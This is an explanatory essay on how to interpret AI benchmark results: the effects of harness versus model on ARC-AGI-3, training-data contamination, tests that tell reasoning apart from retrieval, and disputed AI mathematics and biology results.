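A specialised model's score depends on its architecture, the puzzles it trained on, the training method, the number of passes and how its answers are selected. We shouldn't attribute the score to the architecture until someone has replaced the architecture and kept the rest the same. A comparison with a general language model doesn't isolate the architecture's effect, however large the gap in scores, because other factors also differ.

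How strongly a score indicates general ability depends on the puzzle. Sudoku and maze rules never change, so a model can learn one procedure and reuse it. Ordinary programs already solve both, and a neural network's success mainly shows that it can learn long computations. ARC changes the rule with every task, so success can be evidence of learning, but only if we know when the model saw the demonstrations and how similar its training puzzles were to the test puzzles.

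Success beyond puzzles would be further evidence for these architectures. Engdahl and colleagues mention HRM-Text, a later language model with a billion parameters and strong results in reading and mathematics, so at least one of the designs may be more widely useful. Showing that the architecture is the cause would still require comparing the model with an equally large and carefully tuned transformer.

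To start testing whether the architecture explains BDH-CQ's result, Pathway could train four models, using BDH layers or transformer layers, each with and without repeated passes. All four would use the same puzzles, number of parameters and software for ranking answers. If the transformer with repeated passes also solved about 118 of the 400 tasks with similar computation, the repeated passes and the training would explain the result. If it fell well short after careful tuning, or needed several times the computation, that would be the first good evidence that BDH's architecture is responsible.

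## How much of a score belongs to the model, and how much to its harness?

ARC Prize tested HRM by replacing its network and keeping the rest of the system. The opposite experiment keeps the network and replaces the software around it, called the harness. Any rise in the score then can't come from a new architecture or new training, because the weights haven't changed. Some of the most useful results of this kind come from ARC-AGI-3, where several teams have run the same commercial models on its games in different harnesses. One harness raised a model's score by 97 percentage points on one game but didn't raise it at all on another.

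### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, and 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private, which means ARC Prize shows them only to the commercial models it tests. The remaining 55 are fully private and reserved for ARC Prize's competition.

On each level, the scorer compares the number of actions a system takes, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

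If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking, running code and calling tools do not. Under the testing rules in *ARC-AGI-3*, official runs stop once a system has used five times the baseline, so the system that needs 100 actions would reach the limit at 50 and score zero for the level instead of 1%.

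Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. A system that matches the baseline on the first four levels but takes twice as many actions on the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25)/15, or 75%. If it never finishes the fifth level, it can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final result is the average over all games.

The human baseline has changed since the launch in March 2026. Originally, the baseline was the second-best player on each level, and each level's score was capped at 100%. ARC Prize found that luck could decide who came second, and that one weak level could lower the score of someone who beat the baseline on every other level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the baseline would become the median player and the cap would rise to 115%. The current rules in *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring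 Methodology* use the upper median, which is the slower of the two middle players when an even number finish the level.

If four people finish a level in 10, 12, 16 and 20 actions and an AI system takes 16, the system scores 56% against the second-best player, 77% against the ordinary median of 14, and 100% against the upper median. ARC Prize's change raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point, but systems scored close to zero at the time. The choice of baseline matters more for a system that finishes many levels.

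A typical person would not score 100%. When ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, it means that at least two people finished each one. In the public set, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished BP35. The human baseline for each level leaves out people who never completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

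### One harness, two unfamiliar games

Before the launch, ARC Prize paid researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested those harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University let the model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. On a variant of the game TR87, the harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1%. On BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

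Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games that the researchers had worked with. The harness therefore carried over to one unfamiliar game, TR87, which six of 12 players finished. It didn't help on BP35, which was much harder for people. The foundation nevertheless concluded that success with a specially engineered harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, and The Decoder described the 97.1% as a result on a known game.

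The 97.1% also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and work out at least one game it had seemed unable to play. ARC Prize accepts this, but kept such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the harness builders'. It argued that a future AGI won't need help designed for a particular task. Without such help, Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch on the semi-private games, at 0.50%.

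### What the official harness threw away

No model can play without a harness, because a program has to show it each grid, collect its move and control what else it sees. Through its harness, ARC Prize told the model that it was playing a game and should try to win. The harness also passed the model's written reply on to the next turn, so the model could leave itself notes.

OpenAI's staff examined the official runs of their model GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history reached 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the history could hold about 42 grids. A person in the same position would have to play from brief notes and the last few dozen screens, without remembering why they had made any of their moves.

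OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other replaces truncation with compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. The weights were the same in both runs, so the 25-point difference came from the test set-up. These figures combine the two settings, so they don't show how much each contributed.

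This weakens an earlier diagnosis. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 runs by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It found that the models noticed what an action did but failed to infer a general rule from it, mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, and learned little from the levels they completed. These sound like limits on a model's ability to learn, but a harness that repeatedly deletes the model's reasoning would also make it look bad at learning.

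The harness probably doesn't explain every failure. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while using the false theory that a click teleported its character. It kept a version of this theory on the second level, where the theory no longer worked. The 37 grids from the first level fit within the history, so the model most likely misinterpreted the game while the evidence was still available.

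The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet responded by rejecting harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepting general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that companies are harder to compare when they use different settings, but thought this acceptable if they disclose the settings and the cost.

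ARC Prize's testing policy now has two official conditions. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the model provider's features for preserving reasoning and compacting long histories. Neither gives the model a code interpreter or web search by default. Systems with other harnesses can appear on a community leaderboard, but ARC Prize doesn't normally verify their scores.

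### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games in both harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort. The lowest and highest levels give a two-by-two comparison of harness and reasoning effort. ARC Prize reports the scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| | No reasoning effort | Maximum effort | Effect of effort |
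|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 35.2% | 62.7% | +27.5 points |
| Provider Adapter | 96.7% | 98.6% | +1.9 points |
| Effect of harness | +61.5 points | +35.9 points | |

On average, changing the harness added 48.7 points and raising the effort added 14.7. The interaction is the difference between the effect of effort in one harness and its effect in the other:

interaction = (98.6 − 96.7) − (62.7 − 35.2) = −25.6 points

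The 100% limit on scores accounts for nearly all of the negative interaction between the harness and reasoning effort. If the two effects simply added up, Astra would have scored 35.2 + 61.5 + 27.5 = 124.2% with the better harness and maximum effort, so even a perfect score would have produced an interaction of −24.2 points. The interaction therefore doesn't show that reasoning effort hardly matters once a model can keep its earlier reasoning.

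We can partly avoid this problem by measuring how far each score falls short of 100%. In the Standard harness, raising effort from lowest to highest cut the shortfall from 64.8 to 37.3 points, or by 42%. In the Provider Adapter, it cut the shortfall from 3.3 to 1.4 points, or by 58%. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter removed 95% of the shortfall at the lowest effort and 96% at the highest. By this measure, effort may help just as much in the better harness, but the games are too easy there for us to see it.

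The 58% is very uncertain, though. ARC Prize reports a single run for each setting, and the scores in the Provider Adapter don't rise steadily with effort. The best score, 99.9%, came at the third-highest effort level. Differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

The two-by-two table also doesn't show an odd result in the Standard harness. Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. A possible explanation is that a model with private reasoning turned off does more of its thinking in its written replies, which the Standard harness keeps. With low effort, more of the thinking may be private and therefore lost. If so, the setting called "none" moves some of the reasoning into the replies rather than removing it.

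The Provider Adapter provides no information about the games and no tools. It returns the model's own earlier work. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Any customer can use the same features, so it seems fair to count the higher score as the model's ability under normal conditions. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it expects a future AGI to manage with only the notes it chooses to write. Astra was already fairly good at this and invented a compact shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

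### Dividing the credit between model and harness

Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the semi-private games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

Changing the model therefore accounts for 54.9 points of the 92.1-point difference. The other 37.2 come from changing Astra's harness, together with a small change in effort. We could instead change the harness first. If Sol gained the same 25 points on the semi-private games as it did on the public ones, it would reach about 33%, and changing the model would account for the remaining 67 points. The model's share is 60% if we change the model first and 73% if we change the harness first. Neither figure is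 the true one, because how much a harness adds depends on the model it is used with.

A difference in scores that is due to the model could also have several causes. Astra may differ from Sol in architecture, size, data and training, and we can't tell from the scores which of these mattered. The two runs of Sol are more useful for the debate about architecture, because they show that a low score, even on a test designed to measure learning, doesn't prove that the network can't learn.

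### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize had expected that even an AI system that solved a game would probably need to explore more than a person did, so the number of actions would still separate humans from AI. This was true of the winner of a 2025 preview competition, a small network that learned which actions changed the screen and scored 12.58% by searching widely.

Astra did not fit this expectation. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game's mechanics usually plays about as efficiently as people. Without the cap, a system that finished a level in 48.3% of the baseline's actions would score about 430%. With it, the benchmark can no longer distinguish Astra from a much better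 system.

This is important evidence under Chollet's definition, because needing few actions means learning from little experience. But the action count excludes what a model learned from similar games in training and how much it thinks between moves. People had about 20 minutes per game, whereas a model can work through a huge number of possibilities before each action. The maximum-effort run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game plus small bonuses. The human baseline is also not an especially strong player, since it is the median player among those who finished.

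ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The games are much more orderly than the real world. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

### Answers, tools and memory

Harnesses can help in very different ways, and the same score can mean different things as a result.

| What the harness provides | Example | What a high score shows |
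|---|---|---|
| Solutions | An ARC Prize program that replays human moves and scores 100% on all public games | Nothing about the model |
| General tools | A code interpreter and a searchable record of the game | The model can use tools to work out an unfamiliar game |
| The model's own earlier reasoning | The Provider Adapter | The model can learn during a game if it keeps its reasoning |

Some harnesses fall between the first two rows. They contain no solutions, but they give the model a strategy that their designers worked out for this kind of game. WorldModeler, for example, has about 600 lines of instructions that tell the model to write a simulator of each game and keep correcting it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it scored 45.1% on the public games. The Duke team's newer harness, PRO-LONG, has a prompt of about 30 lines and scored 41.2% with the same model. WorldModeler also showed the model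 images, so the longer instructions explain at most part of its lead of about four points.

Detailed help can even make a model perform worse. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs, which won the first stage of this year's competition, found that hand-made tools hurt its small open model and that letting the model improvise in Python worked better. The third-place program had extra machinery for generating and choosing between possible moves, but its best run had all of it turned off.

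### One log file, several models

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues at Duke, 2026) is a good test of general tools because it compares the same models with and without one addition, a log file. The baselines are ordinary coding agents, in which a model can write files and run code. With the addition, the harness automatically records every action and every grid in the log, which the model can search with text commands or its own programs. The harness doesn't summarise anything or pick out what is important.

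On the 25 public games, adding the log raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 by between 15.7 and 21.0 points. GPT-5.5 rose from 24.0% to 41.2%, averaged over five runs. The gains were concentrated in games where the current screen doesn't reveal the rules. In one of these games, the player moves two blocks through a maze at the same time. GPT-5.5 scored 34.2% without the log and 100% in all five runs with it. Without being told to, it wrote its own simulation of the game and searched for routes of more than 50 moves.

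The researchers then removed tools one group at a time, which shows how the log and the tools depend on each other.

| What GPT-5.5 had | Score |
|---|---|
| All tools, no log | 24.0% |
| Log, but only the ability to read files | 23.1% |
| Log, file reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, file reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log and all tools | 41.2% |

The model did no better with a log it couldn't search than with all the tools and no log. Most of the gain came when it could write programs to analyse the log. The harness provided the log and the interpreter, but the model had to write the code, so a model that programs badly would probably gain much less.

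A second experiment shows that the log also helps the agent keep working in a small context. Fox and colleagues lowered the amount of text GPT-5.5 could accumulate before compaction from 244,000 tokens to 64,000. Its score didn't fall when it had the log (44.3%, within the margin of error of the original 41.2%), but the score fell steadily without it.

They also tested two models on NetHack, a dungeon game that can last more than 10,000 moves and ends permanently when the character dies. Each agent played five games in a row, and agents with PRO-LONG kept their logs from one game to the next. The score estimates the chance that a human player who got equally far would win. The table gives the best score from each series of five games, averaged over 10 or 15 series.

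| | Without log | With log | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 5.1% | 11.3% | 6.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 | 13.5% | 24.5% | 11.0 points |

No score here is near the maximum, so the interaction between model and harness is easier to interpret than Astra's. The log helped GPT-5.6 more in points, by 4.8, but it helped Kimi K3 more in proportion, multiplying its score by 2.2 compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.6. So whether better models benefit more from a harness can depend on how we measure the benefit. The models also ran in different coding agents, so the difference between the rows isn't due to the model alone. Each series reused the same random seed, so an agent may have remembered the dungeon as well as learning to play better.

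### Opus 5 at 30% and at 100%

The largest claims for harnesses involve Claude Opus 5. The table separates ARC Prize's verified score, published in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), from the scores that developers reported themselves.

| System | Games | Score | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, official harness, high effort | Semi-private | 30.16% | ARC Prize |
| Opus 5 in Strands | Public | 99.95% | Strands Agents |
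| Opus 5 in AVO | Public | 100% | NVIDIA |
| Fable 5 in PRO-LONG, up to 2,000 actions | Public | 94.6% | Fox and colleagues |

Strands is a toolkit for building agents. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes the difference between 30.16% and 99.95% as intelligence that goes unused without a harness. The system follows the PRO-LONG design, which keeps the history in a log file and provides general tools for searching it. The toolkit is general, but the program that connects it to the games was written for ARC-AGI-3.

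AVO began as an agent for making software run faster on graphics processors. In that work it ran continuously for seven days and tried more than 500 ideas. It has a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the main agent gets stuck. For the puzzles, NVIDIA's team kept the agent and changed the tools that connect it to the task, which is good evidence that the design isn't specific to puzzles. AVO completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions, about 12% fewer than VISTA, another harness for Opus 5, used. The team warns that this run was not a controlled experiment and that the difference from 30% doesn't measure AVO's contribution.

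One problem is that the public and semi-private games differ, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier, while the current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private, fit the first account. The third-placed competitor in this year's contest also found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the score on hidden ones.

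Developers can also study the public games, run them repeatedly and report the best result. In Fox and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over single runs but scored 60.1% when only the best of its five runs on each game counted. A public score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developers say how many times they ran each game.

A comparison on the same games still suggests that the harness has a large effect. In the official harness, Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, which brought the total for all models to six. Opus 5 therefore completed at most six of the 25 games there, compared with all 25 in Strands and AVO, and the harness probably made much of that difference. On one of the games, BP35, the better model probably made much of the difference, because Opus 4.6 had scored zero on it in the original Duke harness and Strands uses a later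 version of that harness.

Even the verified 30.16% may reflect more than a general ability to learn. ARC Prize attributes the score to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The article says the score could also be explained by Anthropic training Opus 5 on similar puzzles after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize suspects that such training happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks.

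Some evidence for this comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on one kind of puzzle, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Using the same harness for every model doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the effects of any training on similar games are already in the weights.

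## How can reasoning be told apart from retrieval?

If Anthropic trained Opus 5 on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, the model's score partly reflects practice. The same doubt applies to most impressive results from language models. Critics often express it by saying that the model only retrieved the answer, which can mean several things.

A model asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 could reach the same answer, 5,050, in four ways. It might have memorised the answer, since the question appears in many books. It might search the web and copy the answer. It might apply the formula n(n + 1)/2, which would also give it the sum from 1 to 837, or 350,703, a number it has probably never encountered. Or it might never have encountered the formula, and work out that the numbers pair up into equal sums.

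Getting 5,050 from memory or from a website requires no mathematics. Applying the formula requires some, because the model has to recognise that it fits and then calculate correctly, and most exam questions require no more than that of people. Finding the pairing trick unaided is closer to what people mean by discovery. But there is no sharp line between applying known methods and finding a new one, even for professional mathematicians. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) draws on an idea from the mathematician Terence Tao and treats contamination as a spectrum, which runs from reproducing a published solution towards recombining known results and techniques. Such recombination can be legitimate research.

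### Tests that rule out copying

The weakest test is to cut off internet access, which stops a model from looking up the answer but not from recalling what it memorised in training. Cutting off access matters most once a result is public. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a claim that the older GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable then reproduced one of the results in their chat interfaces. The older models may have had the ability all along, or they may have looked up the result, since chat interfaces can often search the web. Even without a search, the users now knew which problem to ask about and that an AI could solve it.

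Access to the literature sometimes makes no difference. Adamczewski and Bloom report that agents with an offline collection of mathematics papers did no better than basic agents on OEIS Open, a benchmark of unsolved conjectures about number sequences.

A private holdout is stronger, because a model can't have memorised problems that nobody has published. First Proof applied this to research mathematics, using problems that its contributors had solved in their own work but whose proofs they had never posted online. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of the ten problems in the first round had been open for years before the contributors solved them. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and had thirty experts referee the 39 answers without knowing their source. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing grade. Ten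 problems are too few for a precise score, though, and a holdout becomes less private each time someone sends it to a company's servers to test a model.

Problems written after all of a model's training has ended, including any fine-tuning, give similar protection without having to be kept secret. But a new problem can still be an old one in different words, since its writer may not know that someone solved it decades ago.

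### Gemini and the unprompted colours

Private and newly written problems can be so similar to the training data that a model hardly needs to adapt. ARC Prize found a sign of this while verifying the score of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on its earlier grid puzzles. The model receives each grid as an array of digits, which people see as colours. The prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the benchmark's colours for those digits. A model that knew the ten colours but not which digit each one represented would guess both correctly only once in 90 tries.

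*ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC-AGI data. The public tasks use the same colours as the private ones, so this isn't evidence that Google had the private tasks. But it fits ARC Prize's suspicion that leading models have trained on many similar tasks.

The paper describes how a company could do this. A model generates new tasks in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them. A program checks the answers, and the model then trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of tasks.

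As a simplified example, suppose that every task applies three different rules in sequence, chosen from a list of 100. This gives 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 possible sequences, and a model trained on three million randomly generated tasks would see about 95% of them. A private task would have new grids, but the model would almost certainly have practised its sequence of rules. A search of the training data would find no copied test items. Even so, the model would only need to recognise a familiar sequence, while a person would have to work it out.

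Chollet's definition counts this practice as experience, so the same score is evidence of less intelligence than it would be with less practice. The model may still be very useful, and people improve with practice too.

ARC Prize concludes that private test sets must differ in kind from the public examples. For ARC-AGI-3, it considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This limits overlap between the games in the benchmark, but it can't detect overlap with games that an AI company has made for its own training.

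### Changing the numbers or the rules

Another approach is to alter a familiar problem so that the memorised answer is wrong. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make a benchmark called GSM-Symbolic. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered scores further, by about 65% in the worst case. In a problem about counting kiwis, for example, some models subtracted the ones described as smaller than average.

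Even then, new names and numbers hardly affected GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study. Small drops are also hard to interpret, because a score of 95% on 100 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points, and new numbers can make the arithmetic harder.

Changing the rules of a task is a more severe test. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks under unfamiliar assumptions, such as addition in base nine, where the digits stop at 8 and 25 + 47 is 73. GPT-4 still solved some of these problems, but it did consistently worse than under the usual rules, apparently because it had learned methods that worked best in familiar conditions. People would also make more mistakes in base nine, so a drop in accuracy shows that a model relies on practice, but not that it can't reason.

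The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a more recent test of this kind, because some resemble well-known games but have different rules. ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout, and scored zero on it. In another game, the model correctly described a mirror effect, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of using that observation. In both cases it retrieved an analogy from its weights when it needed to adapt. GPT-6 Astra later completed nearly all the games it was tested on when its harness preserved its reasoning, so language models don't inevitably make such false analogies.

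### Tracing an answer to its sources

Researchers with access to the training data can estimate which documents an answer depends on. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. In simplified form, the influence of a document d on an answer y to a question q is

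influence = ∇log p(y | q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d)

The two gradients are the changes to the weights that would most increase the probability of the answer and of the document. H measures how sharply the training loss curves in different directions. A large positive result means giving the document slightly more emphasis in training would have made the answer more likely.

For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions tended to depend on different documents. For simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, the influential documents rarely contained the answer. They often explained a procedure through a formula or code, and the same documents influenced the answers to many questions of the same type.

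This is direct evidence that the models were applying general methods rather than copying answers, but it doesn't show that they invented any, because the methods were in the documents. The formula is an approximation, and Ruis and colleagues could search only a sample of the training data. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the leading closed models.

### Models that stop at a chosen date

The most demanding test is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date and ask it to make a discovery that came later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A model that succeeded could not have copied the theory from its training data.

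Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained small models of this kind, called Ranke-4B, for historical research, with cutoff dates such as 1913. They used about 80 billion tokens, roughly half a percent of what DeepSeek-V3 trained on. If such a model failed to discover relativity, it might simply be too weak. A success would need careful checking too, because a misdated book or a modern preface in the training data could reveal the answer. The question could also reveal the central idea, for example by asking whether gravity might be a curvature of spacetime.

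Unsolved research problems can test much stronger models in a similar way. If nobody has solved a problem by the time a model's training ends, the model can't have learned the solution from published text.

### Ten "unsolved" problems with published solutions

It can be hard to know whether a problem is unsolved. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted his post.

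This was retrieval with a search tool. It was still useful, because specialists had missed these solutions, and an old paper may describe a problem in different terms. But it didn't show that GPT-5 could find proofs that nobody had found before.

AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of these were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They except a few famous problems, including the unit-distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced an AI-generated disproof of the conjecture in May 2026.

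### Sixty-eight open problems

Tao has pointed out another weakness in the evidence from AI mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Companies also rarely disclose how much they spent or how much people helped. Adamczewski, of the research institute Epoch AI, and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid these problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed among the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026.

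To solve a conjecture, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. In the first results, from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none.

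Epoch made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists the results of all the attempts, which cost over $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
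| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. For n = 4, the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier constructions had a largest number of about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as we like if n is large enough.

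Its proof uses linear algebra to construct a series of matrices, then builds the sets from them. While studying the proof, Bloom found that he could explain it more naturally in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. This is hard to explain as simple copying. The repeated solutions to the two problems that Astra solved within the fixed budget are also hard to explain that way. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. A model reproducing one memorised proof would be unlikely to vary it so much.

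Judging how new the ideas are is harder. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small, overlooked change to an existing method can solve even a famous open problem. They expect specialists will need time to distinguish significant new ideas from repackaged old ones.

The set will also become less useful for ruling out memorisation. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through a large release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). All those solutions came after the latest training cutoff Epoch knew of for the models it had tested. For later models, Epoch plans to leave out any problem solved before the model's training ended.

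### What became of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts?

That release, on 6 October 2026, consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by a model that OpenAI had not made public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them.

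OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, and the rest depend on human checking. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals. It cited MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expected most results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. One of the best-known claims is a special case of the Hodge conjecture. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial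 Times article, experts had still not verified the proof in late November and found it hard to understand.

The manuscripts are weaker evidence of how the model reached its answers than Epoch's experiment is. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results and did not identify the problems the model failed to solve. It told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, responded that such claims should count as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

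Some of the proofs seem to go beyond known methods. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. The manuscript proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier results ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues note that the proof contains a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with particular properties, but that the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. So the proof may be both a major advance and a recombination of known ideas.

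Another manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Earlier researchers got stuck trying to define the whole numbers within the fractions in a particular way, and the model's proof avoids that step. If the proof is right, it is better evidence of a new approach than a proof by a familiar route would be. But the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

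Lean can show that a proof is valid, but not where its ideas came from or whether an accompanying paper describes the same proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper.

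Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas in its result. OpenAI denied this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). An open problem has no published solution to copy, but a partial one may exist in someone's private files or chat history.

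### The enzyme dispute

Biologists had a similar argument in the same month. Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a large database of DNA sequences for interesting new examples of these enzymes. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme.

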